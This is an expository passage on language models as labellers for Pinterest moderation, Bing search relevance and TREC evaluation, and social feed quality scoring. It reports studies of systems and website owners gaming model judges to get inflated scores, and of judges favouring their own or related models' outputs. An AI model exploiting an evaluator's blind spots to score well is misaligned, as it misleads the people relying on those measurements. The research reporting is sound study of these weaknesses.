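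Suppose a platform decides to allow nude paintings, and specialists change the labels of 12 paintings in its 200-item gold set from violating to harmless. A model that still applied the old policy perfectly would get 188 of the 200 items right, or 94%, despite ignoring the change. Tian and colleagues consider a test against the new labels sufficient to detect a labeller that has become worse at the rules that still apply. To find out whether a labeller has adopted the new rule, staff would also need to check the 12 paintings separately, because models often keep applying a definition they learned in training, as Alloula and colleagues found with chatbot requests.

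Twelve paintings may also be too few to test the new rule, in which case the specialists need to label more. A policy change can also make trends misleading, since measured prevalence may fall only because the platform now counts fewer things as violations. Pinterest sometimes relabels past samples so that figures from before and after a change are comparable.

### Checking for drift

A model that passed its tests at launch can become less accurate later, so Pinterest regularly repeats two checks:

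- **New content, same model.** Pinterest tests the model on the newest items in the gold set. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the model can't handle new kinds of content, such as a new way of disguising violations, and leads to an investigation and possibly a new prompt.
- **Old content, same model.** Pinterest runs the same model and prompt on the version of the gold set that it used for the original baseline. Since neither the content nor the settings have changed, a different result points to a software fault, an unintended change in something the system relies on, or randomness in the model's output.

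The check on new content is harder to interpret. Pinterest chooses new gold items partly because they differ from the old ones, so a lower score might only mean that the new items are more difficult. Having ordinary reviewers label them too would help, since their accuracy should also fall if the items are harder for everyone.

Pinterest keeps using a fixed version of a model where the supplier allows it, and tests every update. In area A, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 18 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so the effect of switching between them without a test could be mistaken for a large change in what users see.

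Outsiders have observed similar changes in commercial models. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and used the same version of each page throughout. Every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the pages, using DeepSeek in both English and Chinese. They also sent the pages weekly to OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful text. They recorded how often each system refused or flagged a page.

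Between July and September 2025, the refusal rates of all the chatbots changed, while OpenAI's moderation service stayed constant between announced updates. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. Some changes were sudden and unannounced. GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic about Israel rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, and GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%. The researchers collected at most ten pages per topic, so these percentages represent only a few pages.

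To see whether the abortion results were due to chance, the researchers repeated four requests to GPT-4.1 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating the page the other 12 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. A single run can therefore miss a page that the model usually refuses.

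This study measured refusals to repeat text, not labels, and it had no expert answers to show whether a change was an improvement. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusal messages also gave the length of the page as the reason. But like Pinterest's check on old content, the study sent fixed content to the same system repeatedly, and its repeated requests show why Pinterest's check should include several runs. Each round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and at least $150 for GPT-5, so the researchers could not afford to repeat everything 100 times. A small gold set is much cheaper to rerun. At the GPT-4o prices used earlier for advertising, labelling 1,000 items ten times would cost about $48, and the experts would not have to label anything again.

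Individual labels can also change while the overall result stays almost the same. When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel about 60,000 comments in a later batch, 2.4% of its labels were different, but the relationship between toxicity and reply depth barely changed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models identical questions about moral dilemmas days or weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%, though the models' average positions barely changed. The test allowed some randomness, so the changed answers don't prove that the models themselves had changed. Changes that cancel out do little harm to a prevalence estimate, but if a platform used such labels to remove posts, it might keep a post up one day and remove it the next.

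### What people do when nobody reviews most items

Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day. Willner described human reviewers as making a thousand decisions a day. At that rate, reviewing every item once would take over 1,000 people, and getting a majority vote on each would take over 3,000. People instead oversee the system by deciding what the labels should mean, how much error is acceptable and when to stop trusting the model.

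These checks depend on the gold labels being right, and specialists sometimes change them. Dobi and colleagues' results for area A came after specialists had reconsidered labels in the gold set. Such corrections can favour the model if specialists recheck only items where it disagreed with them. They would then fix labelling mistakes that had counted against the model but leave those it shared, so its score could rise but not fall. Rechecking some items where the specialists and the model agreed would reduce this risk.

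These checks control the overall error rate without verifying each label, so many wrong labels will go unnoticed. Pinterest can accept this because it doesn't use the labels to act against posts.

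## Relevance labels for search at Microsoft Bing

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has used language models as labellers alongside human experts for most of its quality measurement since late 2022, months before OpenAI published its moderation workflow. It does this even though nobody at a search engine can settle whether a result is good in the way Pinterest's policy specialists can settle whether a post breaks a rule they wrote. The quality of a result depends on what the person searching wanted.

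A relevance label records how useful one page is for one search. To compare two ranking systems, engineers run the same searches through both and turn the labels of the results into a score. A common score, nDCG, starts from

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where gᵢ is the grade of the result in position i, so a good page counts for more near the top. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. If a system returns three pages with grades of 3, 0 and 2, its DCG is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The order 3, 2, 0 would have scored 4.26, so the system's nDCG is 0.94. Engineers average this over many searches, and can do so before any user sees the new system.

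Ideally, searchers would label the results themselves. Hired labellers have to guess what the searcher wanted, and they can all guess wrong in the same way. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of people who type a site's name because they want to visit it. Labellers who don't realise this will give a search engine no credit for finding the site.

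### Comparing labellers with searchers

Thomas and his co-authors, who all worked at Microsoft, compared labellers' judgements with those of searchers. Bing had asked employees, contractors and members of the public to tag results from their own searches as good, neutral or bad, either as they searched or soon after. This produced about 2.5 million pairs of results, from about 50 countries, in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. A labeller is accurate on a pair if it gives the preferred result the higher score. The team used this feedback to choose a model and a prompt, and then had the model label results at scale.

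| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost | Relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 | 1/15 |
| Employees | +24% | 8 | 1/100 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 |

At these prices, one employee label costs as much as 160 model labels. The employees were mainly scientists and engineers who worked on search metrics, so GPT-4's small lead over them is more impressive than its lead over the crowd. But Microsoft gave no absolute accuracy figures, and outsiders can't check the results because the data is private. The test searches also came with descriptions of what the searcher wanted, and Thomas and colleagues expect the model to be less accurate on ordinary searches without them.

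Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of the results the model recently labeled, and staff investigate any change in how often the assessors' labels differ from the model's. Large changes are rare, and staff agree with the model about as often as with the assessors. Bing also has the model repeatedly relabel a fixed set of searches, much as Pinterest reruns its model on old content to detect drift.

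### How much the prompt matters

For a public test, the Bing team used 2004 data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1991. Research groups submit search results for a shared set of topics, and assessors judge the results. In the 2004 data, the assessor who labelled the documents for a topic had also written the topic, and so was the closest thing to a real searcher.

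The team used an in-house version of GPT-4 to label 3,000 documents and tried every combination of five optional parts of the prompt. Each part had a different average effect on the model's agreement with the assessors.

| Part of the prompt | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Score topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade | +0.21 |
| Explain which documents count as relevant | +0.06 |
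| Describe what the searcher wanted | +0.01 |
| Tell the model it is a search quality rater | −0.04 |
| Ask the model to simulate five raters | −0.13 |

Kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across the 32 prompts. In earlier studies, two groups of trained assessors had a kappa of 0.52, and crowd workers had between 0.24 and 0.52. These are rough comparisons because the studies used different samples of documents.

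The team then wrote 42 paraphrases of the prompt that had the highest kappa, and the paraphrases' kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. The original prompt defined the top grade as "highly relevant, very helpful for this query" and scored 0.64. A plainer version that defined it as "great match" scored 0.72. The researchers could not tell from the wording which versions would do better. Policy prompts can be similarly sensitive to phrasing.

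A gold set makes this problem manageable. The researchers split the documents randomly in half 1,000 times, and each time picked the paraphrase that did best on one half. In 989 cases, that paraphrase also beat the original prompt on the other half. Choosing a prompt this way is therefore fairly safe if future searches resemble the ones in the gold set.

### UMBRELA and the TREC campaigns

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built UMBRELA, a free version of Bing's labeller that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of the team were at the University of Waterloo, but one member, Nick Craswell of Microsoft, had also worked on the Bing study, so this was not a fully independent check.

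They had UMBRELA relabel passages from five years of TREC, 2019 to 2023. Its agreement with the human assessors was modest, with a kappa of 0.31 to 0.37 on a four-grade scale and 0.42 to 0.50 when the only choice was relevant or not. But when the researchers scored each year's competing systems with both sets of labels, the systems came out in nearly the same order. They measured this with Kendall's tau:

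τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau was between 0.87 and 0.94, which means the two sets of labels disagreed about which system was better in 3% to 6% of pairs of systems. Thomas and colleagues cite a tau of 0.94 between different human assessors on an older collection.

TREC then used UMBRELA in its 2024 campaign, on 77 sets of results from 19 teams. The organisers took new queries from Bing's logs shortly beforehand, so that GPT-4o could not have learned the answers in training. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) reports a tau of 0.89 on the 27 topics that NIST assessors labelled entirely by hand. Calculated separately for each topic, tau averaged only 0.55.

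UMBRELA was generally more lenient than the assessors. For a question about the Roman general Marius, it gave the top grade to a passage that described him without naming him. The assessor had marked the passage irrelevant. The assessors also made some odd choices. For "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", one assessor gave the top grade to a passage about Jews of Eastern European heritage.

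TREC also tried two ways of combining people and the model. In one, assessors saw only passages that UMBRELA had not rejected. In the other, they also saw its grades and could change them. Both cut the number of passages assessors had to read by about 40%, but neither produced system rankings noticeably closer to UMBRELA's than fully manual labeling did. The study concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual labels for comparing systems. Because the study did not have two people label the same topics, it can't show how much of the disagreement on single topics was ordinary variation between people.

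### Why poor labels can still rank systems correctly

The formula for Pinterest's measured prevalence also applies to search results. If a share p of a system's top ten results are relevant, a labeller with recall r and false positive rate f marks a share f + (r − f)p as relevant. As long as r is greater than f, a better system gets a higher score. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%, a labeller would have a kappa of 0.5 on a set in which half the pages are relevant, about the same as UMBRELA at its best. It would still put these three invented systems in the right order:

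| System | Relevant according to people | Relevant according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 65% |

The differences between the systems are half as large when measured with the model's labels, so engineers would need more searches to distinguish systems that perform similarly. A single search has too few results for the labeling errors to average out, which helps explain the lower agreement on individual topics.

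The method can also fail when relevant pages are scarce. *NormasTCU* (2026) found that, in a specialised Portuguese-language collection, model labels were acceptable for comparing search systems by nDCG but inadequate for comparing them by the share of relevant results in the top ten.

The formula also assumes that the labeller makes mistakes at the same rate for every system, which is hard to guarantee when some systems rank their results using a model similar to the labeller.

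### When a system ranks with the labeller's model

In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) argues that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem. A model that decides whether a page is relevant is doing what a ranking system does, so anyone with a good enough labeller would use it to rank. Soboroff works at NIST and co-authored the TREC 2024 study.

Suppose the engineers behind system A do this. A finds 100 candidate pages for a search, of which 40 are relevant. The labeller's model approves 32 of these and 18 of the other 60, and A moves the 50 approved pages to the top. People would find about 64% of A's top ten relevant, up from 40% but still below C's 70%. Measured by the model's labels, however, A scores 100% and C scores 65%.

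If C's engineers improve it until every result in its top ten is relevant, C will still score only 80%, behind A, because the labeller misses a fifth of relevant pages. Soboroff calls this a ceiling on performance, because no system can score higher than one that agrees completely with the answer key. He acknowledges that human labels impose a ceiling too, but he considers human performance the right ideal for a search engine.

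Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined the problem using the TREC 2024 data. Clarke's team had entered a system designed to exploit automatic labelling. It collected the top passages from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade and compare them, and sorted them accordingly. The entry ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the assessors' labels. The team had used a different prompt from UMBRELA's, so keeping a labeller's prompt secret may not prevent this kind of exploitation.

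They then simulated every team using UMBRELA to re-sort its results. This generally improved the systems according to human labels. But twelve of the re-sorted systems had an nDCG above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 on human ones. Among the top five systems, the two sets of labels gave different orders for seven of the ten pairs.

Even without the re-sorting, tau was only 0.51 among the top 20 systems, compared with 0.89 among all systems. The best systems are the ones that researchers most need to tell apart. Some of this drop would probably occur with any labels, because the top systems had similar scores and people had judged only 27 topics. There was no second set of human labels to show how well two groups of assessors would have agreed on the ranking of these 20 systems.

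Website owners could also exploit a labeller. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that models consistently gave inflated grades to passages that did not meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence. Their grades could be highly sensitive to passage length and superficial word cues, which website owners can change without making a page more useful.

### Newer evidence of bias

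In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Balog, Metzler and Qin of Google DeepMind tested whether model labellers favour model-based rankers. They used human labels to put passages in the best possible order, then compared this with the order produced by several rankers. Measured against the human labels for 2019, the ideal order had an nDCG of 0.89, and the leading ranker, built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, had 0.75. Measured against labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the ideal order scored 0.86 and the ranker 0.95.

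Rankers built on Google's older T5 models also beat the ideal order on Gemini's labels, so the effect was not limited to Gemini rankers. The models may share the same mistakes, or they may recognise relevant passages that the assessors mislabelled. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it treats the human labels as correct. The researchers found no sign that Gemini preferred AI-written text, as its grades did not rise when another Gemini model rewrote the passages.

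In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight ranking models into labellers. These labellers tended to score the ranker built on the same model highest, followed by rankers from the same family. The labellers matched or beat UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of comparisons with human labels, which supports Soboroff's view that ranking and labelling are one task.

Current models still show this kind of bias in other work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models ranked it. The size of the bias varied widely between models and was unrelated to the quality of their answers, so choosing the most capable model as the labeller would not necessarily reduce it.

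### Replies to the case against model labels

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised the circularity problem early but suggested it might not arise if the labeller is too expensive to use for ranking or has information that the ranking system lacks. Cost is a weak safeguard, because prices fall and a system can use the expensive model on its top few results. Extra information is a better safeguard. Soboroff accepts that a model trained on human labels for the test topics could fairly measure systems that had not seen those labels.

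Another reply is that the human labels, rather than the model's, may be wrong. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) looked at searches where one ranking scored higher on human labels and another scored higher on a model-based measure. Three models from other families each agreed with the model-based measure in 74% to 79% of cases. But these were also language models, so they may have shared its biases.

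Bing's feedback from searchers is a stronger answer, because it can show when a model is more accurate than hired labellers. Thomas and colleagues said their data did not yet show Bing over-fitting to the model's quirks, but warned that this could change as models are used more in ranking. Bing had already retrained parts of its ranking system on the model's labels, and the team said this produced about six months' worth of improvement in one step. If they measured that gain with the same model's labels, the labels could have exaggerated it, but the paper does not say how they measured it.

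### Combining human and model labels

TREC continued to use both human and model labels in its 2025 campaign. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that combined labels from several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked systems in close to the same order as human labels on 22 topics, with more disagreement on individual topics. The same two systems came first and second under both sets of labels, but the system ranked fourth on human labels came eighth on the models' labels.

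One precaution is to use different models for ranking and labelling. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) did this for a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, with both human and model labels. As a check, the researchers also tested a ranker based on the same model as their labeller. It did not come first, which is reassuring, though a biased labeller could still have placed it too high.

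*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) proposes having a model write a short program for each topic, optionally guided by a few human labels. The program then grades every page. This makes the labelling easier to inspect, because people can read the program to see what raises a page's grade.

A small human sample can also correct the model's average error. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) adapts the prevalence-estimation method described earlier to search. One test on a public benchmark estimated the share of relevant results in the top four. Adding labels from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human labels reduced the standard error of that estimate from 4.45 to 3.50. Reaching the same precision with human labels alone would take nearly 50.

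Divekar, who works at Amazon, also used the method to choose between three versions of a live system. The method needed 100 human labels, which took an expert two hours. Amazon then tested the versions on real users, and the one the method had picked did best, with daily sales up by about 4%.

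## Scoring posts and videos for quality in social feeds

Relevance labels record how well a page matches a search query, but people usually open a social feed without typing one. Most large platforms therefore predict engagement, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching to the end, and show each user the items with the highest predictions. This keeps people on the platform. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2020 experiments in which users who got a largely chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months.

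### What engagement leaves out

People often engage with things they don't value. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that posts get more engagement as they come closer to breaking the rules, even from people who say afterwards that they disliked them. Pages can also easily get engagement by copying popular posts. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the US, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mostly reposted material that had already drawn a strong response.

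*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one. The engagement-based feed contained more emotional posts attacking the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Milli and colleagues also found that users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

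Platforms have a commercial reason to care about quality too, though the benefit can take months or years to appear. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality measures in its ranking formula. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks and had more than recovered after three months. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks, so they would have seen only the early drop in engagement from favoring quality.

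A quality measure usually enters the ranking as one more term in a sum. In a simplified version,

score = predicted chance of a click + w × quality

where w is the weight that the platform gives to quality. Suppose a clickbait video has a 10% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.2, and a documentary has a 7% chance and a quality score of 0.8. With w at 0, the clickbait ranks first. At 0.05 the two videos tie, and at any higher weight the documentary wins. The platform can choose w by deciding how many clicks it is willing to give up, but it still needs a source for the 0.2 and the 0.8.

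### Three standards for one video

No single written rule defines quality for labellers. Facebook has had professional raters grade posts on whether they inform, connect or entertain. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", and YouTube tries to identify sensational tabloid material.

A comedian's video that mocks one party's voters as fools, but is original and factually accurate, scores well under company guidelines that reward those two qualities. If the platform surveys viewers, the other party's supporters may give it top marks and the people it mocks may give it the lowest. If the platform aims to reduce hostility between the parties, the video scores badly regardless of who watches it.

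Even if a model applied each of these standards perfectly, its scores would still conflict from one standard to another. Company guidelines are the easiest to test a model against, because staff can build a gold set from them, but viewers may not share the company's taste. Survey answers reflect viewers' tastes, though people can enjoy things that are false or that harm others. Scoring posts by a social aim can account for those harms, but it may demote posts that users want to see.

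### Asking the viewer

A platform can collect viewers' opinions by asking a small random share of users a short question about one item, such as "Is this post worth your time?" It then trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' 2024 workshop were using such surveys. Random selection matters because a small group of very active users produces most likes and comments.

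One platform said the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers was typically around 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both followed a bell curve, the video with the higher prediction would get the better answer in about 56% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Such predictions are a poor guide to one person's opinion of one video, but they can still improve a feed over millions of choices. Answers for the tenth of videos with the highest predictions would average about a third of a standard deviation above the overall mean.

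In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. The question doesn't mention accuracy, so the effect presumably arose because some of the posts that people considered a waste of time were also false.

The wording of survey questions changes the answers. Workshop participants had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. It was also hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering "not good" and four grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

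In January 2026, Meta described a newer system for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, and trains a small model to predict their answers. Much of the model's input is predictions that the main ranking system has already made about the same person and video. The model was right 71.5% of the time, up from 59.5% for Meta's earlier rules of thumb, but more than a third of the videos it identified as a match were not.

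In a live test on over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Rule violations fell by only 0.34%, so making a feed suit people's interests much better may barely reduce violations.

The choice of survey question may matter more than the model. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, used nearly 200,000 answers that Meta collected in 18 countries to test whether each of three questions helped predict if a person would come back the next day. Without any survey answer, predictions were right 78% of the time. Knowing whether people found a video worth their time added nothing, and knowing whether it matched their interests added almost nothing. Asking how likely they were to return for more posts like it raised accuracy to 83%.

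The question that had reduced misinformation therefore did not help predict return visits. The better predictor also matches the company's interests more closely than the user's, since people may well expect to return for videos they wish they watched less.

Meta then used predicted answers to the new question in a 14-day live test. It moved a video up if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76%, moved it down if the chance was below 38%, and left the rest alone. Visits rose very slightly, and users reported and rejected fewer videos. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether users benefit in the longer term.

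### Scoring posts for hostility

People may not notice a feed gradually making them dislike the other party's voters, so a survey about single posts could miss that effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent the posts to a server, which scored them and returned them in a new order.

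An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the procedure:

1. A small classifier picks out the political posts.
2. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reads the text of each one and answers eight yes-or-no questions. They ask whether the post expresses:
   - dislike of the other party's supporters
   - support for undemocratic practices
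   - support for partisan violence
   - support for undemocratic candidates
   - opposition to cooperation between the parties
   - distrust of people in general
   - unwillingness to mix with the other party's supporters
   - rejection of facts that favour the other party
3. The number of yes answers is the post's score. A score of four or more counts as hostile.
4. The system moves hostile posts down the feed, and those with higher scores go further. It removes nothing.

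The threshold of four has odd effects. Someone might write, "You can't trust anyone now, least of all that lot with their fake job figures, and I wouldn't have one in my house." This post could score four, with one point each for distrust, dislike, rejecting facts and refusing to mix with the other group, although it supports nothing undemocratic. These four attitudes tended to appear together in the participants' feeds. A brief post backing one undemocratic candidate might score only one or two and keep its place in the feed.

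Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) introduced the scoring method in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. They had GPT-4 grade 200 posts from 1 to 3 on each of the eight attitudes and compared the totals with those of human coders. The rank correlation was 0.75. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects agreement for chance, was 0.78, compared with about 0.90 among the human coders.

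Agreement was much worse on some individual attitudes. On support for undemocratic practices, alpha was slightly below zero, but the coders had given 99% of posts the lowest grade, which left little variation on which to measure agreement. The results for rejecting the other side's facts are more worrying, because GPT-4 chose the coders' grade only 56% of the time and this attitude was among the three most common in the X feeds. The X experiment also used a different model, shorter definitions and yes-or-no answers, so the earlier agreement figures may not apply to it exactly.

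Despite these errors, the labels worked in a laboratory test. Jia and colleagues showed each of 558 people one of three political feeds and measured their animosity towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Animosity averaged 74.8 after a feed ranked by engagement, 69.3 after one that used GPT-4's labels to move hostile posts down, and 69.0 after one that used human labels.

In the summer of the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 people completed the ten-day X experiment. All were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. After three days with a normal feed, some participants spent a week with hostile posts moved lower in their feeds. Others got extra hostile posts, which the researchers took from the feeds of participants with the same politics. Each group had its own control group, whose feed stayed the same.

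Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings towards the other party on a thermometer scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw 91% fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more hostile posts were 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. The effect was similar for both parties.

These changes of about two degrees out of 100 are small. The team compares them to about three years of growing hostility in the United States, but that trend is slow. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. Nobody yet knows whether the warmer feelings last. In a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that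 results from one platform may not hold on another, or on the same one a few years later.

Likes, reposts and time spent did not change significantly in the experiment. People shown fewer hostile posts averaged 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 for their control group. That gap could be due to chance, but a platform would want a larger test before concluding that the change does not reduce engagement.

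The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports on a later, larger test, in which 9,386 people used altered or normal feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months. The five alternative algorithms included one that added news from credible sources and another that moved toxic posts down. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. Time spent rose slightly on X and fell slightly on the other two platforms. Users rated their experience slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, while polarisation fell by 0.03.

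### KuaiMod: learning from complaints

In *VLM as Policy*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe KuaiMod, a moderation system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that uses a vision-language model, a language model that can also take images. They liken it to common law, in which judges reason from earlier cases. KuaiMod has a list of violation categories and thousands of labelled videos to learn from, rather than a long rulebook. Kuaishou uses complaints from users to keep the model up to date.

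For each video, the model first describes the frames and then checks the title, on-screen text and speech for violations. If the answer is still unclear, it uses viewers' comments. It then assigns a category and gives reasons. To train it, annotators labelled 24,562 videos and a larger model wrote out the reasoning for each label. Further training used pairs of right and wrong answers.

Kuaishou updates the model daily:

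1. The system collects videos with many reports, dislikes or negative comments, and others that are very popular or well rated.
2. It provisionally treats the disliked videos as violating and the others as acceptable, and picks out those where KuaiMod's verdict was the opposite.
3. Human reviewers settle these disputed cases.
4. The model trains on the results, which number only in the hundreds.

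Sometimes the reviewers agree with the model rather than the users. The training example then includes an explanation of why the video might upset some people but doesn't break any rules, so that the model learns to separate personal sensitivities from shared standards.

Meta trains its survey models to predict the viewer's own answer, which no reviewer can overrule. At Kuaishou, a thousand dislikes can get a video checked again, but a reviewer decides what KuaiMod should learn from it.

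KuaiMod correctly classified 92.4% of 1,000 test videos. It caught 357 of the 422 violating videos and wrongly flagged 11 of the 578 acceptable ones. GPT-4o, without training on Kuaishou's cases, reached 76.2% accuracy, and an open model trained on the same videos reached 82.3%. The test was easier than real moderation because it included only videos on which the annotators had agreed, and because the acceptable ones came from a queue of high-quality videos that nobody had reported and almost nobody had disliked.

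In live tests on two of Kuaishou's services, KuaiMod checked videos with more than five reports, and the company stopped promoting those that KuaiMod labelled as violating. The rate of user reports fell by 24% on one service and 19% on the other, while the number of daily users and the time they spent barely changed. But if a platform stops promoting heavily reported videos, reports will probably fall even if many of the labels are wrong. Kuaishou could measure how much KuaiMod's labels contributed by adding a comparison group in which it stopped promoting the same number of reported videos, chosen at random.

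### What a model can know about one viewer

A model that sees only the post has to give it the same score for everyone. If half the viewers of a chess lecture would rate it 5 and half would rate it 1, the average score of 3 matches none of their opinions. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most people but harmful to someone with an eating disorder. Whether a message feels like harassment can also depend on the history between the sender and the recipient, which may not appear in the text.

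A platform can also use what it knows about the viewer, but a viewer's behaviour doesn't always show what they care about. Someone who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress. Kuaishou feeds KuaiMod's categories into its recommendation system, which can then learn which kinds of video each user objects to. Kuaishou still filters out illegal and severely harmful videos for everyone. In a live test, this personalisation raised total time spent by 0.063%, which is weak evidence about whether the feed got better for its users.

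Viewers know whether a health video interested them, but they often can't tell whether its advice is correct. A model or a specialist can check the advice, so a platform that wants videos to be both accurate and interesting needs more than one score.

### Who chooses the standard

Jia and colleagues argue that feeds ranked by engagement already promote certain values implicitly. They want platforms to make these values explicit and suggest that the public could help choose them. At present the company usually chooses them, even when it surveys its users. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can keep testing survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

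Political standards also raise fears of censorship. Jia told Northeastern Global News, in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, that this was why the X experiment reordered posts without removing any. In her team's earlier study, though, warning labels made conservatives feel their freedom of speech was under threat, while moving or replacing posts did not. People may object less to changes they can't see. In the X experiment, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience. A platform that used such a score without telling its users would probably get few complaints, but they would have no chance to disagree.

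Users could instead choose how their feeds are ranked. According to Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025), Piccardi's team has released its code so that others can build their own ranking systems. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are developing customised feeds for Bluesky. But on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use the ranking controls. The default setting also makes a large difference. According to internal Meta documents, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when it was already on. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by users' stated preferences reduced hostile posts but might reinforce echo chambers.

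Another option is to rank posts without judging their content. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) describes a Bluesky study in which a redesigned feed showed people less contentious material without making their experience worse. Brady, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight in *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* that the new algorithm gave less prominence to the politically extreme accounts that engagement ranking over-amplifies. This approach doesn't need a model to read the posts, but it still applies the standard that a feed should resemble the platform's wider conversation.

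### How creators may adapt

The browser experiments changed what participants saw but gave people posting on X almost no reason to write differently. Creators would have a reason if a platform adopted such a score for everyone. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge expresses the hope that journalists and politicians would then become less hostile in order to reach more people, which would make the effect larger than in its experiment.

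Creators could also learn to evade the scoring without changing their message. The X system scored only text, so a hostile slogan inside an image would not have counted. A writer could fall below the threshold by dropping one of four hostile remarks. Search engines face the same problem with pages written to get high ratings from a model labeller.

Some signals are harder to manipulate than others. A creator can't easily control who gets a random survey, but groups of users already report or block posts to suppress opponents. Some platforms limit how much these actions count, or score users by how trustworthy their reports are. Platforms have also found that posts tend to be higher quality when people who usually disagree respond well to them. To exploit that signal, a creator would have to win over both sides or control convincing fake accounts on each.

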